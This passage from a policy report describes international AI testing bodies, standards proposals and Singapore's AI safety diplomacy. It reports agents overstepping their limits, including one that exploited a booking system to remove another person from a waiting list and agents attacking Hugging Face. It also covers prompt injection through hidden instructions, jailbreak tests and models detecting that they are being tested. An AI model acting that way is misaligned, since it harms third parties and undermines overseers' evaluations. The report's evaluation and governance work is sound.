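It is less certain how far Singapore is leading the writing. The announcement does not name a project leader or editor, but the rules let the proposer nominate the leader, so a Singaporean probably holds or has held the post. The agencies say the text builds on their domestic testing tools. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, mentions one of these tools, Moonshot, alongside Inspect, the British equivalent. At the least, Singapore has decided what the committee should discuss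 and which methods it should start from, which is more than most countries of its size have done.

The proposal would make red teaming (a form of adversarial testing) and benchmarking more consistent. It would explain what each can and cannot show, how to interpret the results and how to document them. It would describe the concerns a test should address but set no specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. Leaving out numbers makes agreement easier and keeps the text from going out of date, but a laboratory that tries fifty prompts and one that tries fifty thousand could both claim to have followed it.

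### How far the standards reach frontier risks

The proposal for part 8 names the risks of invented facts, toxic language, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. These affect far more people every day than any laboratory accident, but the list omits loss of control and help with biological weapons. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and is aimed at chatbots, summarisers, recommenders and code generators. A generous reading might include some agents, since they also work by producing text, some of which other software carries out as commands. But the agent that broke into Hugging Face did its damage over many steps in other people's systems, and a tester who examined only its answers to single prompts could have missed the danger.

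European standards deal even less directly with frontier AI. The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk AI systems, which are mostly defined by their use, for example in hiring or medical devices. The request doesn't cover the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so the code of practice serves in place of a standard for those duties.

The gap is partly deliberate. Standards committees work best when practitioners already agree on most of a method and need a common text, and people who test for loss of control do not yet agree. A standard written today might make every laboratory repeat a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But committees could already standardize how testers record the time they had with a model, the tools they could use and what they were not allowed to see. The same format would suit both frontier and chatbot evaluations,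 and countries could vote for it without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

The American centre CAISI works more directly on the problem of agents. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and in February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work. The first is to help industry develop standards for agents and to secure American leadership in international standards bodies, the second is to support open-source protocols, and the third is research on the security and identity of agents. Research on identity could help a company find out whose agent is attacking its servers. NIST's main justification for the programme is that businesses may be slow to adopt agents unless they are trusted and can work together. Preventing an agent from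 escaping its developer's control would fit under security, but NIST did not make it a separate aim at the launch.

An American text on agents could move quickly through SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariat, and the United States can propose a new project like any other member. If American companies had published their own specification first, the committee could adopt it as a Publicly Available Specification by a simple majority of the participating members that vote in an eight-week ballot. Singapore or Norway would have one vote each, but American companies would already have made the document's main choices. To influence those choices, the smaller countries would need engineers in the earlier American discussions, where they have no vote.

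## The international network of government AI testing institutes

Engineers from a few smaller countries already work with American engineers before a text reaches a standards committee. They do so in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of ten government bodies that test AI models or study how to test them. As of July 2026, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

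### From safety to measurement

The US Departments of Commerce and State launched the group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, at a two-day conference in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States was its first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's three original subjects as the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models that others build on) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

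Members confirmed the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably mattered too. CAISI, the American member, was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a turn away from "safety". The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own name. Keeping "safety" in the network's name would have been awkward for CAISI, the most powerful member, whose departure would have hurt the others more than a name change.

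The network's work changed less than its name, since its joint tests had always focused mainly on testing methods. But its stated purpose has moved towards helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence, and risk assessment is less prominent. The network's guidance for evaluators, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), explicitly does not cover how to interpret results. For example, it can help a tester measure how well a model answers questions about hacking, but not decide what level of skill is too high.

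### What an institute needs

An institute needs an agreement with the developer before it can test an unreleased frontier model, because only the developer has the model. The agreement has to settle how long access lasts, whether it can be renewed and what the institute may publish.

It also has to settle what kind of access testers get. The simplest kind lets them send prompts and read the answers. That is too little for many rigorous audits, according to earlier research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources behind AI evaluation. Some tests require access to a model's internal workings. Others require a version without its usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a question about explosives, testers can't tell whether it could have answered.

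The staff must know how to draw out a model's best performance, a skill known as capability elicitation. They try different instructions, tools and settings, and read long transcripts to see why an attempt failed. If they do this badly, they can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

Computing is expensive because good tests involve many repetitions. In the network's 2025 test of hacking skills, institutes gave an AI agent ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). A single run of one model could have used nearly 3 billion tokens if every attempt had reached the limit. Many attempts stopped well short of it, but the testers then repeated the exercise with other settings.

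Finally, an institute has to keep the model, the developer's secrets and its own more dangerous test questions secure. It also needs a sealed environment that prevents an agent from reaching other people's systems. This is difficult even for a well-equipped institute, as the summer's incidents at the British institute showed.

The network's joint tests have required much less than this. They used models already on the market, most of them open-weight, so institutes could take part without negotiating access to anything secret. The tests therefore show little about whether members could examine an unreleased model together.

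### Ten languages and 6,000 prompts

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024 that tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three sets of questions. The American institute's part covered general knowledge in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the report does not name them or describe what they contributed.

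The second exercise, in February 2025, was much larger. Singapore led the main part, with Japan as co-leader, and the United Kingdom led a smaller part on cyber security. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and about 700 English prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

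Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them all on Moonshot, its open-source testing tool. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments against a guide Singapore had written.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. The machine judge was less dependable than these averages suggest, disagreeing with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages and on almost 19 percent in Japanese.

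Native speakers also noticed patterns that a percentage would not have shown. In Kiswahili, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, a model would begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, the models avoided flat refusals, which the institutes attributed to politeness. A judge that only looked for a clear "no" could misread both kinds of answer. The reviewers' discussions also led the institutes to add a "not applicable" category during the exercise for answers that fitted neither label.

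Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, with nearly the same settings, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Repeated runs in a few languages were consistent enough that the institutes analyzed only one run per language. Translation caused more trouble, because some prompts kept English names or references to Japanese media figures, and these might have led a model to answer oddly. The institutes concluded that prompts should be adapted to each culture, not just translated.

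### Agents, fraud and Kenya's ten tasks

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom again led on cyber security. The United States did not take part.

To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but contained a trap, for example a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but vague, such as a request to email somebody who shared a name with another contact.

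The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. An agent could fail by behaving unsafely, by refusing an innocent task or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks, so the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. Some agents noticed that the setting was artificial. One made up a false identity for a Social Security application and added that it was important to use such simulations responsibly.

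Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, roughly one in eight, and the tools they needed. These tasks covered phishing and impersonation. Most of the others came from public collections, including a set France contributed, and the institutes had to adapt some of them from chatbot tests. Kenya therefore changed what agents had to do in every language, which is a larger contribution than translating other people's questions. But Singapore's institute ran the tasks, and its guide determined how people scored the answers.

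Translators also needed local knowledge for the code, because they had to decide which parts of a tool a Kenyan or Korean programmer would write in English. If they translated a customer's name in the task but left it in English in the tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might look less capable than it was.

Machine judges did even worse than in the chatbot test. Their verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient. In one case the judges treated a transfer from stolen bank accounts as an innocent request. France's institute noticed that the judges had to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. It wrote a simpler prompt without this step and tried it on a model of its own.

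### What changed when the testers changed

The cyber security part was the closest the network has come to a controlled comparison of testers. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles. They first used a common set-up to make sure their systems were consistent, then each changed different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

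Most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. One model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the harder puzzles it failed, but doubling its token limit hardly improved its score, so it was probably wasting the tokens it had. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than anything else the testers examined.

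Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, affected one model's results but not the other's. South Korea separately varied the temperature in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect. Two institutes using different temperatures could therefore get the same result in one test but not in another, so they need to record the setting even when it seems unimportant.

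The most useful finding was that results often changed when a test was repeated. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but failed them in others, so a single attempt at each puzzle could have produced either result for more than half of the set. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run for each model and language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks, so small gaps between languages in that part of the exercise are weak evidence of a real difference.

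### Large and small institutes

Countries' roles in the exercises did not depend only on their size. The table uses records that Adan and colleagues compiled from the published reports. They estimated the numbers of contributors from the order of names in the third report.

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Named contributors to the agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
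| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 |

By this measure Singapore did as much as the United Kingdom, although the comparison covers only joint work, not the testing each institute does for its own government. Singapore had chosen to work on languages, where it had an advantage, and it owned the software that most members used to run their tests. Kenya had four contributors. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing.

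As far as the reports show, Canada did not run models either, so money is not the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues note that the documents are not enough to establish whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run tests or agreed to specialise in other work. Specialising can make sense, since ten institutes would gain little by buying the same computers to run the same prompts. But a country that has never run a test cannot easily repeat one when it doubts the result. In the agent exercise, the Kenyan reviewers were among the best placed to see that the machine judges were misreading Kiswahili, but had little control over them.

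Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test, including its scoring. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the American think tank IAPS, suggests joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help members that lack resources. Kenya probably needs both, since the right to run a test is of little use without the computing power to run it.

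### From a shared method to a standard

By October 2026, the network had published no further joint test of this kind, though Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller one together on 12 office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI reports that agents in that test could finish the work correctly and still mishandle private data. The network as a whole turned to writing down what its members agree on. In February 2026, it issued a list of practices and open questions for automated tests, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

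The fuller guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It is written for third-party evaluators and covers automated, computer-graded tests of language models. In line with the lessons of the joint tests, it advises evaluators to run several trials of each question, check machine judges against human graders on a representative sample, and report any sign that a model has detected that it is being tested.

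The guidance also suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups. Testers use a handful to explore, 70 to 80 percent to refine their instructions and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final run. Without that unseen group, they may keep adjusting the instructions to suit the questions they have already used, and report a score that the model could not match on new ones.

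The guidance does not cover the tests most relevant to frontier risks, which are tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things. Starting with the easier part was reasonable because members could agree on it, and they plan to turn to agents next. But the summer's incidents all involved agents, and the guidance, the network's first agreed document, came out in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face.

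The guidance does not say which steps small institutes should drop when money is short. France's institute addressed this question in a paper for the Seoul meeting. The paper recommends first identifying what result would change a decision, then starting with a light test and going further only if that test finds something.

The guidance is voluntary, but it could become part of a standard in several ways. It builds on a document by NIST, and a NIST consortium of companies and researchers is to write "zero drafts" of testing standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. NIST would then submit these early texts to the private sector's standards process. The guidance also recommends Moonshot and the British tool Inspect, both of which appear in Singapore's proposal to SC 42. In Europe, the code of practice requires companies to show that their evaluations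 are valid and reproducible, and keeping records as the network suggests would help them do so.

The network gained some political support on 9 November 2026, when nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) recognises the role the network "can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions. That sentence endorses the network but gives it no money, deadline or new power. Four of the nine governments belong to the network in their own right. The United States and Singapore, which ran the pilot with Britain, did not sign that day.

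### Access by permission

The network cannot order a developer to hand over a model. Most of its members rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, and a company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. These members therefore face some of the same pressure as auditors that want their contracts renewed.

The EU's AI Office is an exception, because the AI Act gives it the power to evaluate models. Other members might benefit indirectly if using that power helped the office develop better evaluation methods. They would probably see little of what it learned about a particular model, since developers would insist on keeping the details confidential.

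Most countries are outside the network, which covers only about 35 even if every EU state counts as represented. India is not a member, although the third exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu. Of the four smaller hub states in this report, only Singapore has its own seat. Finland is represented through the EU, and Norway and the United Arab Emirates are outside the network.

Norway has a partial substitute in a statement it signed with the United Kingdom on 12 November 2026. Under it, the British institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, intend to share good testing practice and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no legal rights or duties and does not guarantee Norway access to any model. Norwegian officials may learn a good deal from British colleagues who have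 tested unreleased systems, but developers' confidentiality terms will limit how much those colleagues can tell them.

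## Singapore: influence through testing and convening

Singapore needs such help less than Norway does, because it has its own seat in the network and a leading part in the joint tests. But no company based there trains a frontier model, and its market of about six million people is too small for it to dictate terms to the companies that do. Its influence comes from test methods, guidance and meetings. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and technology, has taken part in almost all of this work.

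### AI Verify and its testers

Companies can use AI Verify, a toolkit developed in Singapore, to check whether their AI systems give fair and robust results, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, works with the private sector on AI standards. In 2026 Singapore extended its testing tools to newer kinds of AI, releasing a starter kit for chatbots and other language-model applications in January and one for agents on 14 October.

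The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that IMDA and the foundation consulted government agencies, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI on the second kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel. The kit has testers examine an agent's result and also which tools it used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, pointed to recent reports of agents misbehaving. In one, an agent trying to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. That agent could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place.

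The kit suits organisations that deploy agents, such as a bank that builds one on another company's model. It would help a frontier developer less, because checking whether an unreleased model could attack other companies' systems requires a much more demanding test.

The foundation also accredits outside testers, whom companies can hire before they release an AI product. On the day of the launch, Ng named the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. To qualify, a firm must show that it is competent at testing, has a good track record, can deliver the work and is financially sound. This check is more thorough than the one California will make of auditors on its register. But the criteria The Straits Times lists don't include independence from clients, which the Californian rules stress.

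### The institute and the problem of access

In 2024, Singapore made the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Using an existing centre probably saved time. On 2 October 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said the institute was still working with foreign partners and private testers to build the country's ability to evaluate advanced systems (CNA, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*).

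The institute most lacks early access to models. On 14 October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and announced an agreement with Teo's ministry covering technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. But Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Organisations there can apply, as others can elsewhere, to test their own cyber security with Anthropic's latest released models. OpenAI has a similar programme, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* notes, while the American and British governments have arrangements to evaluate models before release. Singapore's testers can still find faults for developers to fix after a model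 is released, but by then it is too late to influence the release decision.

IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 that deals partly with this problem. The two will develop test methods, tools and benchmarks, with particular attention to agents and to how safely models work in different languages, and will share research findings. They will also work with the institute on how governments and operators of critical infrastructure should get access to frontier models. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* says this work should lead to a white paper on what these users need and what the model suppliers have to consider.

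The subject had become pressing in April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in common software. The company gave access only to a selected group of firms. IMDA approved of giving trusted partners early access because they could strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools, but a country with no firm in the group has to wait.

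IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, IMDA pointed out that Microsoft has its own model and offers many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. Microsoft therefore knows a good deal about access, but it also has a commercial interest in what the white paper recommends, since wider access could bring it more customers. Other government agencies are taking part, which should help. The paper would be even more convincing if hospitals, power companies and other potential users had as large a part in it as Microsoft.

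Through its own partnership with Singapore, Google is working with government agencies to test how agents that operate a computer behave in real-world settings, and with IMDA and the consortium MLCommons to develop safety benchmarks in several languages, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

### A framework for agents

IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. The framework recommends that organisations limit what each agent can access and do, have a person approve riskier actions, test agents before use and monitor them afterwards. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has contributed to Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, though not necessarily to this edition.

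The government's technology agency, GovTech, took similar precautions when it introduced agents that write software. It began with its own employees, allowed no external tools and kept to low-risk systems, according to Entarabi's *OpenAI Opens Its First Applied AI Lab Outside the US in Singapore*. It also logged the agents' actions centrally and tested the system against possible attacks. More than 1,500 GovTech officers now use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

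The framework is less useful against the summer's worst incidents, which happened during developers' own tests. Limiting an agent's access would have been good advice there too, but IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents, and laboratories in California don't have to follow it.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities for making AI safer, and it has brought more people together than any of Singapore's other projects. It comes from the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, an annual forum that IMDA set up. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) presented the first version, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated it.

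In 2025 a planning committee of eight academics prepared a consultation draft. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. All conference participants received the draft and commented over several rounds, in writing and in person. The writers, two of whom worked for IMDA, then revised the text to set out what a wide range of researchers broadly agreed on. The 2026 edition followed much the same process. Each meeting had more than 100 participants.

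| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Countries present | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 academics | 14 members, including IMDA and the Frontier Model Forum |
| American developers with listed contributors | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese companies with listed contributors | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
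| Government testing bodies with listed contributors | EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK | EU, Japan, South Korea, UK |

The most striking change is that Chinese companies took part, particularly as Alibaba had not signed the EU's code by September 2026. China had already sent academics in 2025. People from India's electronics ministry and from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, also contributed to the second meeting, although neither India nor the United Arab Emirates belongs to the testing network. Neither list includes anyone from CAISI.

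Neither report explains how the organisers chose whom to invite, and neither describes a vote. In SC 42 a country can count the votes against a text, but a reader of the Consensus can't tell whether one participant or fifty opposed an idea that was dropped. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name in the list does not commit OpenAI to anything. The industry's position has since grown stronger. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum went from contributor in 2025 to steering committee member in 2026.

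Competitors could agree on a text partly because it concentrates on what both editions call areas of mutual interest, meaning research that a company can share without losing much to its rivals. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash makes people afraid of flying in general. The drawback is that this approach favours subjects on which nobody has much to lose. Both editions also exclude research on AI policy, and with it most of the argument about who should have the power to stop a release.

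Bengio and colleagues nevertheless move closer to policy than the first edition did. They call their report "not a policy document" but sort the priorities by policy area to inform research funding, standards and international coordination. They recommend agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers and shared incident reporting. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. This means that some of the problem lies with rules that their research agenda does not cover.

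The 2026 edition came with a companion report on agents, which uses information from leading developers and sets out ten principles. These include "least privilege" (an agent gets only the access its task needs), traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. For each principle, the report describes the relevant rules or guidance in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Dependable tools already exist for some of these practices, but methods for controlling groups of agents are less mature. This is a serious gap, given that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

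Ministers have used the Consensus mainly as a starting point for further work. Teo said in October that Singapore wanted to work with leading scientists on safeguards and technical standards, and pointed to proposals in the report. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI site, suggests that South-East Asian governments could use the Consensus as a common language for coordinating research and regulation. Research grants, tests or laws that exist because of the Consensus are harder to identify. A research agenda can take years to have such effects, and the clearest result so far is that American and Chinese developers attended the same meeting and commented on the same draft.

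### Small states

Singapore also offers its experience to countries with far fewer specialists, mainly through the Digital Forum of Small States, which grew out of an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992. Singapore and Rwanda prepared the *AI Playbook for Small States* with contributions from several small Commonwealth countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told Commonwealth leaders in Samoa in October 2024 that it was the first playbook of its kind. AsiaOne's *'For the good of our people'* reports that at the same gathering the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, offered to share Singapore's governance frameworks and help with training, especially for smaller states that "otherwise lack access to these tools and methodologies".

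A guide like this can help officials decide what to ask a supplier, though it does not give Rwanda a say over a frontier model. It also reaches governments that the ten-member testing network leaves out. Singapore benefits too, because governments that have learned about AI from its documents are more likely to recognise its methods when they come up elsewhere, such as in a vote on a standard.

South-East Asian countries have an AI Safety Network under ASEAN, their regional association. A panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* thought that countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could influence AI safety by pooling resources and using their combined market power. This would put more direct pressure on developers than a playbook would, since one small market is much easier to ignore than a whole region.

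### What Singapore's ministers asked for in 2026

Tan Kiat How had called for common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting, without identical laws, and Singapore's leaders held fairly consistently to that position in September and October. The Straits Times quotes Tan as wanting enough common ground "so that competition does not become recklessness". He also listed safeguards that designers could build in, such as limiting the systems a model can reach, logging its actions and ensuring that operators can intervene.

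Teo explained in her October statement why companies' own safeguards were "important, but insufficient". A company can filter dangerous answers, verify its users and suspend those who break its rules, but a criminal can avoid these safeguards by downloading an open model and running it privately. An agent can also cause harm without a malicious user. It may misinterpret an instruction, or follow a hidden one on a website and buy something its owner never wanted. Teo proposed adding other defences, including better cyber security and human oversight that increases with the possible harm. The country's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, thought people misusing capable models were currently a greater danger than models escaping control.

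Singapore has also proposed international rules. It joined the call for safeguards that Norway and Finland launched in September. Later that month, Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a treaty setting out broad principles and institutions. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he said it was too late to halt AI development and wanted every country to have a meaningful role, including those without advanced models or large armies.

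Wong made a more modest proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. He advised them not to begin with an "elaborate new international architecture" and suggested a voluntary pilot for reporting incidents. Under the plan described in CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Small groups of countries could lead different parts of the work. The pilot is compatible with a later convention, although a government that dislikes binding rules could be happy to stop at the pilot.

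The most original part of Wong's proposal is to have governments and businesses that use frontier models report failures, including near misses that cause no harm. Most information about the safety of these models comes from their developers. But if a nurse stopped an AI agent from deleting a hospital's patient records, the developer might never find out, and existing laws might not require anyone to report it. Wong took the idea from aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses. A voluntary scheme will probably miss the most embarrassing cases, but even an incomplete collection of near misses would give governments information they can't get from developers.

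### How far others have adopted Singapore's methods

Singapore's best claim to influence is Moonshot, its testing software. The network used Moonshot in the joint tests, but that is weak evidence on its own, since Singapore led much of that work and could be expected to choose its own tool. The members' joint recommendation of Moonshot in their July guidance is stronger evidence. Singapore's proposal to SC 42 shows less influence so far, because other countries may still rewrite most of the text.

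On 22 September Teo said it was "encouraging" that OpenAI had highlighted Singapore's institute in an article on AI safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. She was probably referring to OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day before. Praise from a developer is useful to an institute that depends on developers' cooperation, but it is weak evidence of influence because OpenAI can praise an institute without adopting its tests. OpenAI's article also has a section headed "The United States should lead".

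The agreement with Microsoft is better evidence of Singapore's standing, since Microsoft has signed similar ones with the British and American testing institutes. The companion report on agents also places Singapore's guidance alongside that of the United States, China and the EU, but IMDA helped organise and write it, so this is hardly an independent judgement.

Companies also influence Singapore's guidance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft advised on the kit for testing agents, and OpenAI contributed to both the governance framework and the Consensus. A company that follows Singapore's guidance may therefore be following its own advice. The guidance can still be valuable, because a government has collected and compared the advice and published it for everyone. But companies' involvement makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. If a developer delayed or changed a model because of a Singaporean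 test, that would be clearer evidence of Singapore's influence. The institute has little chance of providing such evidence without access to unreleased models.

### Investment and soft rules

Singapore's critics can argue that a country competing for AI investment will always prefer soft rules. The competition is intense. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office there in 2026, almost half of them American (The Business Times, *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*, 2026). Officials cultivate relationships with the largest laboratories and help newcomers settle in. In May OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI sector (MDDI, *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI*, 2026). The state also has a direct financial interest, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February.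 GIC does not evaluate models, but the same government now owns part of a developer and runs an institute that may have to criticise that developer's products.

Singapore's rules are consistent with the objection. The framework for agents is guidance, the testing kits are optional and Wong's pilot would be voluntary. In September, Wong signed a statement that called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, although Singapore had no such requirement when Schwab and colleagues reviewed its rules in July. This difference is defensible, because developers could not avoid a test by leaving Singapore if every country required it, whereas Singapore might only lose offices and access if it imposed the rule alone. The position also suits a government that wants both safeguards and investment.

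In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo defended a gradual approach on other grounds. She accepted that safety research must lead to standards and often to laws, but warned that badly targeted requirements could give citizens a "false promise" of protection. This concern is fair while the tests are immature, but it applies less to simple duties such as reporting a break-in, which don't require knowing how to measure a model's abilities.

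Singapore also has a commercial reason to take safety seriously. Its investment agency, EDB, says the country aims to be a trusted hub for developing, testing and deploying AI. Banks and other regulated businesses want evidence that a system is reliable before they use it, so a reputation for careless rules would drive away some of the customers that AI companies come to Singapore to find. The government therefore has a stronger commercial reason to insist that products work properly than to confront a developer over a danger that falls mainly on people elsewhere.

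Dependence on foreign suppliers may restrain Singapore more than investment does. Since 19 November 2026, American companies have needed a licence to export certain advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub to tap demand*. In June, Anthropic temporarily took two of its most advanced models offline to comply with an American order barring foreigners from using them. Companies also withhold products for their own reasons. In Hong Kong, for example, neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available. Strict local rules would not cause such a cut-off by themselves, but a government in Singapore's position has to consider how easily it could replace its suppliers.

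Incident reporting gives Singapore a chance to show that it can be firm. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. The request followed the June breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which OpenAI did not report to Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Teo told members of parliament that Singapore's agencies had received no reports of a runaway agent breaking into their systems, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI支持透明通报AI安全事故 具体时限由各国制定*. This does not rule out such a break-in, since the Medicare breach went unreported to Australia for more than two months.

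Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, answered on 15 October that the company would contact any affected organisation as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He also supported turning such rules into law. Because a large developer already supports such rules, a legal deadline would be unlikely to drive investment away.

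## The United Arab Emirates: influence through computing and investment

The United Arab Emirates can offer AI developers electricity, land and money, whereas Singapore has to persuade them that its advice is worth taking. These resources give the UAE's leaders influence over where AI companies build, how fast they grow and who finances them. That is different from influence over safety standards, which would mean, for example, adding a test that a developer must run or changing when it has to report an incident.

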